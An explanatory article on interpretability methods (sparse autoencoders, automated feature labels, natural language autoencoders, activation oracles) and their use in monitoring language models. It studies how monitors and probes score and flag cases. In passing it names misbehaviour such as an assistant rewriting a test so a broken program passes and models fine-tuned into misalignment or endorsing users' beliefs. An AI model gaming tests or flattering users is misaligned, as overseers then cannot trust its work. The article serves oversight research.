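# Plain-English descriptions of a language model's internal features and their use in monitoring

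## Activations, features and monitors: the background

A language model is a computer program that continues text. As it processes text, it holds its working state as long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. Researchers have built software that describes this state in plain English. Some of this software gives each recurring component of the state a permanent label, and some writes a new passage about the state at a particular moment. These descriptions interest people who oversee AI systems because a model's output can look ordinary even when its internal processing is unusual. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the company used written descriptions of internal states when it audited two of its Claude models before release.

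### From text to activations

The target model is the model whose internal state someone wants to describe or monitor. Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains this design as a sequence of additions. The model first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; GPT-3, a 2020 model, has 96. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token separately, using several thousand simple units called neurons. A final step converts the last vector into a score for every possible next token.

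Neither part of a layer replaces the vector it receives. Each computes a new vector and adds it to the old one. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where r is the running sum at a given token, a is what attention adds at layer i, and m is what the MLP adds. This running sum is the residual stream. An activation, in the sense that matters here, is the list of numbers a model holds at one layer and one token while it processes text. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Because attention keeps bringing in material from earlier in the text, and because that material stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, the activation at the last word of a paragraph can carry a good deal about the whole paragraph.

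The model's design does not guarantee that any single number in the residual stream, such as the 300th, has a meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the stream, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Directions that combine many numbers are better candidates for meaning, but the design does not guarantee that they have one either. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note on a Columbia University site, illustrates this by adding a vector at one layer. Every later layer responds non-linearly to the change, so the addition does not simply travel through to the output. Methods that treat directions as meaningful therefore need experimental evidence to support them.

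### Why neurons are hard to name and features are easier

Most neurons inside the MLP respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to name briefly, although they seem the natural things to name because each is a separate unit with its own level of activity. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

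The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A feature here is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to a recognisable kind of content. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of a network with three colours to represent and only two neurons, so the colours cannot each have their own neuron. Sharing neurons works tolerably well when features are sparse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that only a few features are active on any one input, so most of the possible interference between features never occurs.

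A shortage of neurons may not be the only reason one neuron responds to several features. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average error of about 0.8 on the usual training measure. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the error falls to about 0.7. Because training reduces this error, it favours a neuron that responds to two features.

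A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the mixing. It rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, each f is the strength of that feature in x, and b is a constant. Training penalises the network for rebuilding x inaccurately and for using many features at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero. Bricken and colleagues turned a layer of 512 neurons into dictionaries of up to 131,072 features and studied a dictionary of 4,096 in detail. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained an SAE with about 512,000 features on OpenAI's GPT-4o. At a typical token, 64 of these features were active. A person can read through a list of that length, and many of the features on it each respond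 to one kind of content.

The contrast between neurons and SAE features is less sharp than it looked in 2023. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that neurons with a single meaning exist alongside mixed ones in the same layer. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues could control a model's behaviour with about a hundred neurons, as compact a set as SAE features allowed. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Meta's Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons with consistent functions. They found thousands, including a group of six that promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an". But such groups accounted for the contribution of even one layer on only 10.3% of new prompts, so most of the model's work remains unexplained by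 them.

The sum of SAE features only approximates the activation, and the remainder has no label. A feature can also split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, or fail to fire on cases where a more specific feature fires instead.

### Labels and descriptions

Suppose a model is processing this invented sentence: "The invoice is forged, but nobody will check it before Friday." An SAE breaks up the activation at the word "Friday", and one of the active features has the label

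> forged or falsified documents

This is a feature label. Someone, or more often a language model, wrote it once, after looking at passages where the feature was active. The same four words will appear when the feature fires on a history of wartime passports. Now suppose that a different tool takes the same activation and produces

> This statement is about a forged invoice and the days left before anyone examines it. The next sentence probably explains what to do in that time.

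An activation description is a new text written for one particular activation. It is produced by a verbalizer, a language model trained or prompted to turn activations into text. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the verbalizer is trained alongside a second model that must reconstruct the activation from the description alone.

The label is a general claim about a feature, and anyone can test it on as many texts as they like. Unlike the label, the description can mention Friday and relate the forgery to the deadline, a connection that a list of labels leaves the reader to guess. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) argue for free text partly because of this limitation of SAEs, which can express an activation only as a weighted sum of entries from a fixed dictionary. Their first example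 is a couplet whose opening line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, before Claude Opus 4.6 had written any of the next, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to use "rabbit" as the rhyme.

One drawback of free-form descriptions is that their wording doesn't show whether the activation supports them, as with the guess about the next sentence in the description of the invoice. An error in a description does have a narrower effect than an error in a label, which misleads every time its feature fires, and the description at the next token may be good. Descriptions also take more computation. An NLA produces hundreds of tokens for every activation, according to Anthropic. In tests by EleutherAI, a research group that published a labelling method in 2024, the model that wrote the labels needed about 30 tokens of output for each one, which could then be reused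 without generating more.

### How a monitoring system reaches a verdict

For example, a user might ask a coding assistant to repair a failing program. The assistant, which is the target model here, writes some reasoning, edits files and reports success. This produces a transcript, which anyone with access can read, and many activations, which the operator can save if it runs the model itself.

A monitor then scores the case. A transcript monitor is a model or person that judges behaviour from the visible text alone. A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, trained on activations to score one property, such as deception. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) lists misuse, deception and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in the model's input) among the problems that activation monitors are used to detect.

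Tillman and Mossing compare what transcript monitors and probes require. A language model used as a transcript monitor needs only a written instruction, with no labelled examples, but it must process the text again. A probe adds almost no computation, because the target model has already produced the activations, but it needs training examples that someone has labelled as good or bad. In their tests on GPT-4o, which covered harassment, violence, wrong answers and the sentiment of film reviews, asking the model was a reasonable starting point, and probes could do substantially better once they had enough labelled data.

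If the score passes a threshold the operator has chosen, the system flags the case for review. A reviewer, either a model or a person, then decides what happened. The assistant may have rewritten the test so that the broken program passes, or it may have made a legitimate repair that looked odd. When there are many flags, someone must first triage them, which means deciding how urgently each should be examined and by whom.

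A monitor could base the first score in this process on a description. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, built such a system for medical models. A language model acting as judge decided whether someone had tampered with the target model's input, once from descriptions of the target model's activations and once from its answer. The judge never saw the input, so the study compares descriptions with the answer and not with everything a transcript monitor could normally read.

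The operator could instead keep its existing monitor and add the description as a further signal, in the hope that the two make different mistakes. Stacking means combining signals like this, or combining several descriptions with one another. Or the operator could generate a description only after a case is flagged, to show the reviewer what the monitor may have responded to. This last arrangement is the most practical to run because it requires describing only a few activations from each flagged case, whereas Anthropic considers NLAs impractical for every token of a long transcript and for large-scale monitoring during training.

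### Counting a monitor's mistakes

A monitor might score fourteen cases, four bad and ten harmless, from 0 to 100. Suppose the bad cases get 90, 80, 60 and 30, and the harmless ones get 70, 65, 50, 40, 25, 20, 15, 10, 5 and 2. With a threshold of 55, the monitor flags three bad cases and two harmless ones.

The true-positive rate is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags (three of four, or 75%, in this example). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags (two of ten, or 20%). Precision is the share of flags that are correct (three of five, or 60%). All three change with the threshold.

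| Threshold | Bad cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 10 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 55 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 10 | 75% | 20% | 60% |
| 28 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 10 | 100% | 40% | 50% |

Researchers often want a measure that does not depend on the operator's choice of threshold. One such measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the monitor scores a random bad case above a random harmless one. For example, four bad and ten harmless cases make 40 pairs. The bad cases with scores of 90 and 80 score higher than all ten harmless cases, the one at 60 scores higher than eight, and the one at 30 scores higher than six. The bad case therefore scores higher in 34 of the 40 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Does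 Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) uses AUROC to compare prompted language models, specially trained ones and probes.

A monitor with a high AUROC, which reflects average ranking, may still do badly at the only threshold that is practical for its operator. Precision falls as bad cases become rarer, even if the monitor stays the same. A true-positive rate measured under one attack may not hold under another. Hauke and colleagues tried eight attack conditions on their main model, Gemma-3-27B. The judge, working from descriptions, had true-positive rates ranging from 14% to 98%, while its false-positive rate on untouched inputs never exceeded about 5%. Each group had only 50 text cases or 19 images.

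### Why anyone wants words

A probe can produce a score with little compute, but a sentence could explain what triggered the score. A deception probe might return 0.93 on a customer-service conversation because the model lied to the customer, or because it was summarising the customer's complaint about a dishonest salesman. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so the reviewer has to investigate from scratch.

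A probe also detects only the property its makers had in mind, so somebody has to foresee the problem and collect examples of it first. Hauke and colleagues make the same complaint about existing detectors in general, because each requires training for one property on one model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a fault that few people would have thought to train a probe for, in which early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model kept treating Russian as the user's real first language. This led the researchers to training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had been left in another language.

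Denamganaï (2026) observes in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that NLAs are proposed as monitoring tools because their descriptions are readable, but adds that their value then depends on whether the reader can tell a true account of an activation from a false one. Probes are easier to check, because anyone with a set of labelled cases can count their errors. There is usually no known correct answer against which to check a sentence about what a model was representing at a given word, and Anthropic gives this as its reason for scoring descriptions by how well a second model can rebuild the activation from them.

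## How labels for features are written and scored

The features in a newly trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) are numbered but unnamed. There can be hundreds of thousands of them, so researchers now leave most of the work of finding out what each one responds to to language models. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published the basic method in 2023, in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. According to *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in the much smaller GPT-2 and wrote an explanation of the neuron. A model then tried to predict the neuron's activity from the explanation alone. Later work applied the method to SAE features, and mostly changed which passages the first model reads and how researchers test the explanation.

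### Writing the label

The pipeline runs the target model over a large body of text and records where each feature fires and how strongly. It then shows a few passages per feature to the model that writes the label. EleutherAI found that using only the passages with the highest activations leads to labels that are too narrow. On GPT-2, labels written from passages across the whole range of strengths scored better because they also covered weaker activations.

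The prompt also has to show the labelling model which words in a passage activate the feature. Bills and colleagues listed the tokens with the activation beside each one. EleutherAI instead put double angle brackets around the active words. One feature's passages included "he was <<over the moon>>" and "laughing <<till the cows come home>>", which make it easy to guess that the feature responds to idioms. Adding the activation strengths or the output tokens that the feature promotes barely changed the scores, and asking the labelling model to reason step by step made the labels vaguer.

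Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) use a recent version of the procedure in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* to label features for a detector of AI-written text whose decisions people can inspect. For each feature, they sort documents by the feature's highest activation and divide them into equal-sized (quantile) bins, with a separate bin for documents in which the feature never fires. They draw ten documents from across the bins, crop each to about 20 tokens on either side of the peak, and mark every token whose activation is more than 10% of the feature's maximum. They then ask Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for a description of at most 20 words. The labels are often very specific, such as "the word 'thorough'" and "opening square bracket in list or string literals".

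### Three ways to score it

All the standard scores test whether a second model, given only the label, can predict where the feature fires.

Simulation is the original scoring method. The scoring model uses the label to predict the feature's activation on every token of a text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This takes a lot of compute. EleutherAI needed about 24,000 prompt tokens to simulate a feature on five examples, compared with fewer than 800 for the alternatives it proposed in a 2024 paper by Paulo and colleagues.

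In detection, the scoring model receives whole passages and predicts which ones activate the feature. EleutherAI's test uses 50 activating passages, five from each tenth of the range of activation strengths, and 20 random passages in which the feature is inactive. Because the two groups differ in size, EleutherAI reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy on the activating passages and its accuracy on the inactive ones.

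In fuzzing, every passage activates the feature. Some passages have brackets around the tokens that activate it, while others have brackets around randomly chosen tokens, and the scoring model has to identify which passages are marked correctly. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score. EleutherAI treats this correlation as a sanity check because it doesn't regard simulation as the truth either.

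Dugan and colleagues use a variant in which the scoring model guesses the bin that each of 50 documents came from. The score is the rank correlation between the guessed and true bins. They call this a simulation score, but it is based on whole documents, not single tokens, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures of Bills and colleagues. When they tested a general-purpose SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B on academic peer reviews, 65,153 features across four layers scored above zero, but only 22,332 scored above 0.7 and 5,544 above 0.85.

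There is some evidence that higher-scoring descriptions are better. Dugan and colleagues gave Gemini a feature's description and asked it to rewrite documents so that only that feature disappeared. They compared the effect of the rewriting on the detector's output with the effect of switching the feature off directly. Among 124 features whose descriptions scored at least 0.7, the rank correlation between the two effects was 0.78 in the lowest-scoring quarter and 0.87 in the highest.

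### A label that is too broad and one that is too narrow

EleutherAI discusses a feature that fires on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. A hypothetical detection test has ten active passages, six containing "don't stop" and four containing "won't stop", and ten randomly chosen inactive passages, none containing "stop". In this example, the scoring model applies each label without mistakes. Each passage it judges to match the label counts as a flag, and recall is the true-positive rate.

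| Label | Inactive passages in the test | Active picked | Inactive picked | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too broad | Random | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Too narrow | Random | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| Too broad | Five contain "stop" | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 67% | 100% | 75% |
| Too narrow | Five contain "stop" | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 100% | 60% | 80% |

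The broad label is wrong, but it gets a perfect score when the inactive passages in the test are chosen at random. It scores lower than the narrow label only when the test includes near misses, such as a passage about a bus stop.

Simulation has a similar weakness. A passage of 100 tokens might contain "stop" five times, with the feature firing on four of them, twice after "don't" and twice after "won't". If activations are simplified to 0 or 1, a model given the broad label marks all five, for a correlation of 0.89 with the true activations. Given the narrow label, it marks only two, and the correlation is 0.70. Fuzzing doesn't catch the broad label either, because randomly placed brackets will rarely land on an inactive "stop". It is better at catching labels that describe the surroundings of the active word. "Encouragement to keep going" might pick out the right passages, but it doesn't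 indicate that the brackets belong around "stop". In practice even this was difficult for the scoring model (Llama 3 70B), which failed badly on the wrongly marked passages.

Another way to test a label is to have a model write new texts from it and check whether they activate the feature. This can reveal labels that are too broad. For example, the label "the word 'stop'" might produce sentences about bus stops, which would not activate a feature that responds to phrases like "don't stop". EleutherAI tried this on 300 labels, with ten texts for each, and a significant fraction of the labels did not produce sentences that activated their feature. The test can still miss errors because the texts may not cover everything the label describes, as when a model writes ten sentences with "don't stop" and none with "won't stop".

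Dugan and colleagues think automatic labels are generally too broad. Their example is a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the corpus, the label will leave out "Hello" and still get a perfect score, because the test documents come from the same corpus. In an informal check, they had language models turn a subset of labels into exact search patterns. About half matched their features almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

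Labels for a different set of features had the opposite problem. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, labelled 540 features of Llama 3.2 1B that respond mainly to one language, and found an average precision of 0.85 but a recall of only 0.64. The choice of passages probably explains much of the low recall. The labelling model was given only the 40 strongest examples of each feature, which favours narrow labels, while the test used examples of all strengths. The precision may also be too high, if few of the passages that didn't activate a feature resembled those that did. Because a label's score depends on the test passages as well as on the label, a reviewer who sees "score: 0.9" needs to know which passages were used.

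### What labelling costs

Andrylie and colleagues paid about $50 to label and score their 540 features, or a little over nine cents per feature. Writing the labels with GPT-4.1 cost $5, and scoring them on 100 examples each for detection and for fuzzing cost $45. At the same rate, labeling and scoring the dictionary of about 512,000 features that Tillman and Mossing trained on GPT-4o would cost roughly $47,000, or less than $5,000 without the scoring.

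Cheaper models and shorter tests reduce the cost considerably. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. But its price table covers only five test examples per feature, which is too few to judge any single label well.

### What the feature does to the output

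A label written from activating text describes when a feature fires, which may have little to do with how the feature changes what the model writes. EleutherAI found a feature in Pythia, a family of small research models, that fires on assorted function words and punctuation marks. The labelling model found no interesting pattern when it was given only passages where the feature fires. But the feature raises the scores of "her", "she" and "herself" as the next token, and the labelling model identified the connection when it was given that list.

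Gur-Arieh and colleagues built two methods that describe a feature using a list of tokens. The first passes the feature's direction through the model's final step and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The second amplifies the feature while the model processes 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. In both, a language model then turns the list into a description.

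The researchers compared these descriptions with ordinary labels on two tests. For the input test, a model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first group activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the target model continued openings such as "I think" while the researchers amplified either the feature or one of two random features. A judge then picked which of the three sets of continuations matched the description, so a random guess had a one-in-three chance of being right. Across features from Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2, ordinary labels did better on the input test and the new descriptions did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining the two kinds of information worked best overall. The researchers acknowledge that the output test is noisy, but the pattern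 held across models and kinds of feature.

A feature's input description, which covers the text that activates it, can differ from its output description, which covers the words it promotes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues read both descriptions for 100 Gemma 2 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input one, and for another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together. One feature in the latter group fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war, so it seems to contribute to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". For the remaining 13%, the two descriptions had no clear relation.

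Output descriptions can also cover features that the ordinary pipeline leaves unlabelled because they never fire on its corpus, although other text might activate them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from the output descriptions and their tokens, and activated 62% of a sample of such features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, but only 9.1% of those in the MLP layers. Unlabelled features are a practical concern for monitoring because the text that leads to a flag may be unlike anything in the labelling corpus.

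In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compute everything from the weights, the fixed numbers that a network learns in training, so they need neither a corpus nor a labelling model. An SAE has two vectors for each feature, one that determines when the feature fires and one that the feature adds to the reconstructed activation. They compare the first with the model's starting vectors for tokens to estimate which input tokens switch the feature on. They pass the second through the model's final step to estimate which output tokens the feature promotes. They count a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens are similar both in spelling and in the model's own representation, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens.

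By the output measure, about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B qualify. The exact share depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer, so the other three quarters may still have meaning. A feature can respond to a topic or a tone without favouring any particular token, or it can affect the next layer's attention. For the qualifying features, an experiment supported the prediction from the weights. Liu and Deng switched off 100 of them per layer, each on the text that activated it most, and compared the result with switching off a similar feature that had not qualified. The qualifying feature had the larger effect on its predicted token in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model.

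In Llama 3.1 8B, features in the early layers mostly align with input tokens, and those in the late layers with output tokens. An output description of an early feature may therefore be empty even though the feature has a clear trigger.

### When a feature should fire and doesn't

A description can be accurate for every passage that activates a feature even if the feature misses many similar passages. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, give the example of a feature that activates only on harmful requests but may fail to activate on many of them. To measure how often features miss similar passages, they showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also activated the feature. They didn't show it the feature's label, because a low score could then have meant that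 the label was wrong rather than that the feature was unreliable. In early trials, adding automatic labels had also led to texts that activated the features less often.

In an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features tested had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Most of these fired on more than half of the new passages, but 82 fired on half or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. By this measure, around 6% of the apparently clear features are unreliable, which is enough to matter but not enough to show that features often fail to fire. The quality of the passages doesn't seem to explain the failures. Human raters who did not know where each passage came from judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it.

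Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. The true figures may be lower, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that need a long context, which removed 79% of the sample in the largest SAEs. For monitoring, this makes an inactive feature weaker evidence that the text lacks what the label describes. For example, a text may still be about a forgery when the feature labeled "forged or falsified documents" is inactive.

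A low label score is similarly ambiguous, since the label may be poor or the feature may have no consistent meaning. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) separates the two by scoring features without labels. A judge sees four passages that activate the feature at similar strengths and one that doesn't, and must pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. On 56 features from SmolLM2, a very small language model, human judges averaged 65% accuracy overall and 78% for the strongest activations. About one feature in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features much as the human judges did, with a correlation of 0.85. The human judges were the paper's authors.

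A second experiment suggests that what a feature responds to can vary with how strongly it activates. Llama 3.1 70B had to pick out the one passage in five that activated the same feature at a different strength from the others. If strength made no difference to the content, the model could only guess, and would be right about 20% of the time. It found a weak example among very strong ones 51% of the time. A label based on strong activations may therefore be misleading when the feature is only weakly active in a flagged case.

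### Choosing which labels to read

A single flagged transcript can involve thousands of features. With 64 active features per token, as in the GPT-4o dictionary, a 1,000-token transcript has 64,000 activations at one layer, many of them from the same features. A reviewer can read perhaps a few dozen labels, and which ones they read affects what the case appears to be about.

The simplest way to choose features is to take those that fire most strongly. This needs no extra computation, but such a feature may fire strongly on almost any text. Features that fire on more than a tenth of tokens are called high-frequency latents, and their labels can be nearly useless. Andrylie and colleagues selected one such feature because it responds specifically to English. Its label describes it as responding to structural elements in "formal or factual writing", such as numbers, dates and conjunctions, and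 doesn't mention English.

A different method compares two versions of a model. If a model starts to misbehave after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), researchers can look for the features whose activity changed most. OpenAI had used this method earlier, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) describe two limitations of it in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. The method requires a closely related model without the fault, and the features that changed most may not be the ones causing the behaviour.

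They propose attribution instead, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular output. The direct way to find out would be to remove the feature and measure how much less likely the output becomes, but doing this separately for each of two million features would take too long. Attribution uses a linear approximation. For a feature with direction d, at a token with activation a, it is

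δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here ā is the average activation over many prompts, so the second factor measures how far the feature is above its usual level. L is the loss, which is high when the model gives the output a low probability, and g is the gradient of L, the rate at which L changes with the activation. A feature gets a high score only if it is unusually active and increasing its activation would make the output more likely.

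For example, suppose one feature is 8 units above its average and has a gradient of −0.01, while another is 3 units above and has a gradient of −0.2. The first has an attribution of 0.08 and the second 0.6. If L is the negative logarithm of the output's probability, removing the first feature would leave the output about 92% as likely as before, while removing the second would leave it about 55% as likely. The second feature is therefore the more useful one to read, even though it is closer to its average. The approximation fails when the gradient changes a lot between the feature's actual level and its average.

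Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested attribution on two models. One had been fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly, and the other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. They collected pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts, 35 pairs for the first model and 148 for the second, and ranked features by the difference in attribution between the bad answer and the good one. They then amplified or suppressed each of the top 100 features and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. In both cases, the 100 features chosen by attribution included more that changed the behaviour than the 100 chosen by comparing two models, and the average change was larger.

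A monitor that has flagged one transcript has no such set of pairs. The operator could rerun the same prompt until the model gives both a good and a bad answer, but a ranking from one prompt would be noisier than one averaged over dozens of prompts.

The same feature ranked first in both studies, and amplifying it increased misaligned answers by 53% in one and undesirable endorsements by 40% in the other. GPT-5 described it as "long-form political argumentation" based on the passages that activate it most, but as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary" based on the text the model wrote when the researchers amplified it. A reviewer who saw only the first description beside a flagged medical conversation would probably have dismissed the feature as irrelevant.

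## How a model is trained to describe an activation

A verbalizer takes an activation as input, rather than the passages of text that a labelling model uses to describe a feature. This is possible because a language model looks up a starting vector for each token, and a programmer can replace one of those vectors with the activation.

### Inserting the activation

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an activation from layer 18 of the target model comes from a favourable film review. They write a prompt for the verbalizer containing the layer number, a placeholder token and the question "Is this a positive sentiment?", in that order. When the verbalizer processes the prompt, the software inserts the activation at the placeholder's position. The verbalizer's attention can then carry information from that position to later tokens, as it would from an ordinary word, and the verbalizer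 writes its answer one token at a time. The verbalizer usually starts as a copy of the target model, so its vectors have the same number of entries as the activation.

Some methods replace the placeholder's starting vector with the activation. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, instead add the activation to the verbalizer's own vector after its second layer:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

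Here h is the verbalizer's vector at the placeholder, v is the activation, and ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 200), the result is (3, 9). Only the direction of v affects the result, not its length of 200, so activations from different layers are added at the same strength. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing h at this layer instead of adding to it, but during training the vectors at the placeholder positions grew to about 100,000 times their original length.

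The earliest methods, including Ghandeharioun and colleagues' Patchscopes and Chen and colleagues' SelfIE, both from 2024, inserted activations into a model without training it for the task. This is difficult because a model has learned to process the starting vectors of tokens, and an activation from a middle layer looks quite different. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an untrained copy of the target model wrote nonsense when they inserted such an activation. Karvonen and colleagues used Patchscopes as a baseline on seven classification tasks, where it did little better than chance, although they suspect the wording of the prompts was partly to blame. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents training the verbalizer as the remedy for the mismatch between activations and starting vectors.

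### Training on questions with known answers

To train a verbalizer, researchers need activations paired with correct descriptions, and no ready-made collection exists. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, created their own by putting an instruction, such as one to talk like a pirate, in front of an ordinary user message and saving the target model's activations as it processed them. A GPT model wrote questions and answers about the instruction. Pan and colleagues then fine-tuned a copy of the target model, the verbalizer, to answer those questions when given the activations. In some examples the activations came only from the user's message and the reply, so the verbalizer had to rely on information that attention had carried forward from the instruction.

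The abstract of *LatentQA* calls this dataset "pseudo-labeled". The trainers know that the instruction was in the prompt, but they don't know whether a particular activation contains it.

Karvonen and colleagues kept this task and added two more. They call the resulting verbalizers activation oracles and trained each one on a million examples.

| Task | Examples | Source of the text | What the oracle has to produce |
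|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting nearby text | 600,000 | Web pages and chat logs, in equal parts | The tokens just before or just after the activations |
| Yes/no classification | 336,000 | Seven existing datasets, 48,000 examples each | An answer about sentiment, truth, verb tense and so on |
| Questions about instructions | 64,000 | Pan and colleagues' dataset | A short answer about how the assistant behaves |

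Open-ended questions make up only 6.4% of the training examples. Most of the rest are text prediction, which needs no labels because any text supplies both the activations and the correct answers. The tokens to predict never overlap with those that supplied the activations, so the oracle can't succeed by decoding those tokens alone.

In the classification task, two-thirds of the examples supply a single activation, because an oracle given a whole sequence of activations could often recover the text and answer from the text itself, a shortcut known as text inversion. Karvonen and colleagues also vary the position of the activation, from one to five tokens before the end of the text, because oracles trained on a single fixed position generalised poorly.

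Training requires little compute by the standards of the field. It took about 10 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor for Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, and about 90 hours of processor time on the newer H200 for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the variety of tasks mattered or only the number of examples by training two oracles for Qwen3-8B on 400,000 examples each. One was trained only on questions about instructions and classification, while 60% of the other's examples were text prediction. The second did better on most tests even though fewer of its examples were questions, and an oracle trained on the full million examples did better still. The researchers also tried adding SAE feature explanation as a task, but the results were mixed and they left it out.

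This training rewards an oracle for matching the expected answer. It gives no credit for responding that an activation doesn't contain the answer, so the oracle will usually produce one anyway. The questions are also limited to facts the trainers could check, such as the instruction in the prompt, the sentiment of a labelled review or the words that came next. They can't cover a plan the target model never wrote down, because nobody knows the right answer. An oracle that describes such a plan is generalising from easier cases.

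The training does not penalise an oracle for drawing its own conclusions. Anthropic gives the example of a target model that represents several facts about a user but has not inferred from them that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to answer questions about users might make that inference itself and report it as the target model's belief.

### Passing the activation through a list of concepts

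An oracle's answer comes with no indication of which part of the activation produced it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, address this by putting a short list of concepts between the activation and the verbalizer. An encoder, a small network with one direction for each of 32,768 concepts, measures how strongly each concept is present in the activation, keeps the 16 strongest and discards the others. In symbols,

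a′ = W₂ · TopK(W₁a + b)

where W₁a + b gives the strengths, TopK sets all but the 16 largest to zero, and W₂ turns the survivors back into a vector that the verbalizer can take as input. For Llama 3.1 8B, this reduces the 4,096 numbers in an activation to 16 concepts and their strengths. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't choose concepts to suit a particular answer.

Huang and colleagues first train the encoder and the verbalizer together on web text. They cut a passage into three pieces of 16 tokens each. The target model processes the first two, the encoder compresses the activations from the middle piece into concepts, and the verbalizer predicts the last piece from those concepts. They then freeze the encoder and train the verbalizer on questions about what the target model has assumed about a user, such as their job or marital status.

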